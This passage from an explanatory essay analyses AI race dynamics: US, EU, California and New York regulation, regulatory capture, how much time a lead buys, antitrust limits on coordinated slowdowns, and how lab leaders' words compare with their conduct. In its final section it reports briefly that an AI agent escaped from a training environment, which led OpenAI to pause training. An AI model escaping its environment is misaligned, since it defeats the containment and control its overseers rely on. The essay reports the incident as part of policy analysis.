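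A limit on pretraining loss could miss capability gained in later training. According to Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In the basic game-theoretic model, a penalty often failed to change which behavior spread if it left a careless developer with even a small lead. A limit on pretraining alone could leave such a developer with a large lead.

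### What the law already requires

Since June 2026 the US government has had a framework for examining powerful models before their release. The process is confidential and gives the government priority access to frontier systems, according to the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The framework is formally voluntary, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

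A delay for every lab would leave their order unchanged, but stopping only one helps its rivals, and 19 days matter when the leaders are a few months apart. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) mentions, in describing the government's treatment of Anthropic, that the company had refused to remove protections from its technology. If that refusal contributed to the action in June, the government slowed a developer for being careful, which is the reverse of the speed penalty in the models.

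The European Union's AI Act covers far more developers. Those who offer a general-purpose model in the EU have extra duties if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. They must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect models, fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover and make them withdraw a model from the EU market.

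California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 calculations. They have to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model above that threshold, and tell the state about critical incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties from January 1, 2027, and will give developers 72 hours to report an incident.

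SB 53 makes a company's own safety policy something like an enforced pledge. But the company writes the policy, so it can keep a clause that lets it relax its safeguards when a rival is careless. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, about seven minutes of Anthropic's sales.

The EU's maximum fine would be about $2.4 billion at Anthropic's current rate of sales. In the 100-round race, a careless developer had to pay 50 in each of 67 rounds, a total of a third of the prize, before safe work spread. If the prize is $2.45 trillion, that share is over $800 billion. The EU's power to withdraw an AI model is a stronger threat because it could deny the winner part of the prize, although only in Europe.

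| Measure | Whom it binds | Effect on speed | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review before release | Developers that volunteer | No limit, though a review may delay a release | Officials can test the model early |
| US export controls | Anthropic, in June 2026 | Stopped two models for 19 days | None |
| EU AI Act | Every developer of a large enough model sold in the EU | No general limit, but officials can withdraw a model | Tests, inspections and incident reports |
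| California's SB 53 | Large developers that do business there | None | Mostly disclosure, with incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers that do business there | None | Mostly disclosure, with faster incident reports |
| White House Accord | Six companies, by their own choice | None | Internal controls and outside auditors |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, by its own choice | None | Continuous outside access |

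None of these measures sets a common pace, and their thresholds may miss important models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 calculations to train, according to 机器之心. California also counts later fine-tuning, so his figures may not establish which models fall below its threshold. A company with even one model above the threshold still has to publish a framework, but it doesn't have to report on every smaller model. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models.

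### Who gains from the rules

Critics suspected the labs of wanting rules that would protect them from smaller competitors. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists this concern, regulatory capture, along with objections that the staff statement was virtue signalling, that it was naive about China and that the labs could stop on their own. It grants that all the objections have merit.

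Fixed costs favour large firms. An audit programme that cost $20 million a year would take 4 percent of the revenue of a company with sales of $500 million, but only about 0.025 percent of Anthropic's. California exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its heaviest duties. A limit on capability has the opposite effect, because it holds back the leaders first and lets everybody else catch up. A crackdown on distillation would help the leaders most, because it would protect their lead without slowing them.

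Keeping competitors out might reduce the danger, because in the basic model safe work spreads more easily when fewer developers compete. But the public would then depend on two very powerful companies. Altman and Brockman themselves write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

It also isn't obvious that labs should decide how much risk is acceptable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms preferred to race when hazards were low because they counted only their own profits. Labs that set a limit together could choose one that suits them but leaves everyone else in danger. Altman and Brockman say that society has to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but don't propose a procedure.

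Secrecy makes public control harder. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* asked the president in September to publish the rules for pre-release testing of models. Some lawmakers want more than voluntary schemes. In *STATEMENT*, a response to the staff petition, Congressman Gottheimer (2026) asks for mandatory rules. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the sponsors of three state laws, called the recent incidents a "warning shot".

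### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei rejects stopping AI development entirely, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He argues that slowing down could give safety researchers "an extra year or two" while the United States keeps its lead. Whether it could do both depends on how large the lead is and what the followers do.

If American labs are six months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese labs continue at full speed, the Chinese labs catch up after twelve months. The American labs make six months of progress in that time, which leaves six extra months for safety work. If they stop completely, the Chinese labs catch up after six months, and the gain is the same. However much the leader slows down, the extra time it gains before the follower catches up equals its lead.

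Gaining one or two years therefore requires a lead of that length or followers that slow down too. Followers might slow down without an agreement if much of their progress comes from copying American models. Export controls on chips, which Amodei supports, could also slow them. Otherwise the plan depends on its third step, coordination with China, and he concedes that checking compliance would be difficult.

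### When competitors agree to slow down

Amodei also warns that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A pact between competitors to produce less is one of the clearest examples, and it may be illegal even if their intentions are good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it treated competition itself as the problem.

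A lab that limits itself on its own makes no agreement, which may be why Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that labs could adopt "individually". But a lab benefits most from a limit if its rivals accept the same one, and a promise to accept a limit only if rivals do too looks much more like an agreement. Shared safety tests are easier to defend than shared limits on output. A law that imposed the same limit on every lab would remove most of the difficulty, because the labs would be obeying the law instead of making a deal.

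### Words and conduct

Lab leaders have asked for restraint while their companies kept racing. Anthropic's three unreleased models date from the months when Amodei was calling for a slower pace. He could reply that slowing down does not mean halting, and that the company later paused. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had a stronger internal model by November.

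Political spending is harder to reconcile with the proposals. In April, Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, who thought OpenAI's latest policy paper was a real improvement. He also pointed to OpenAI executives' part in Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for policies the industry likes. Brockman, who later co-wrote the call for limits, was among the committee's biggest donors.

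Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence than essays. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. Both companies have now published loss figures that they had long kept secret. Yet each chose when to pause and publish. A binding limit would be a harder test if it stopped one company from training a model it was ready to train while that company still doubted that the other would stop.
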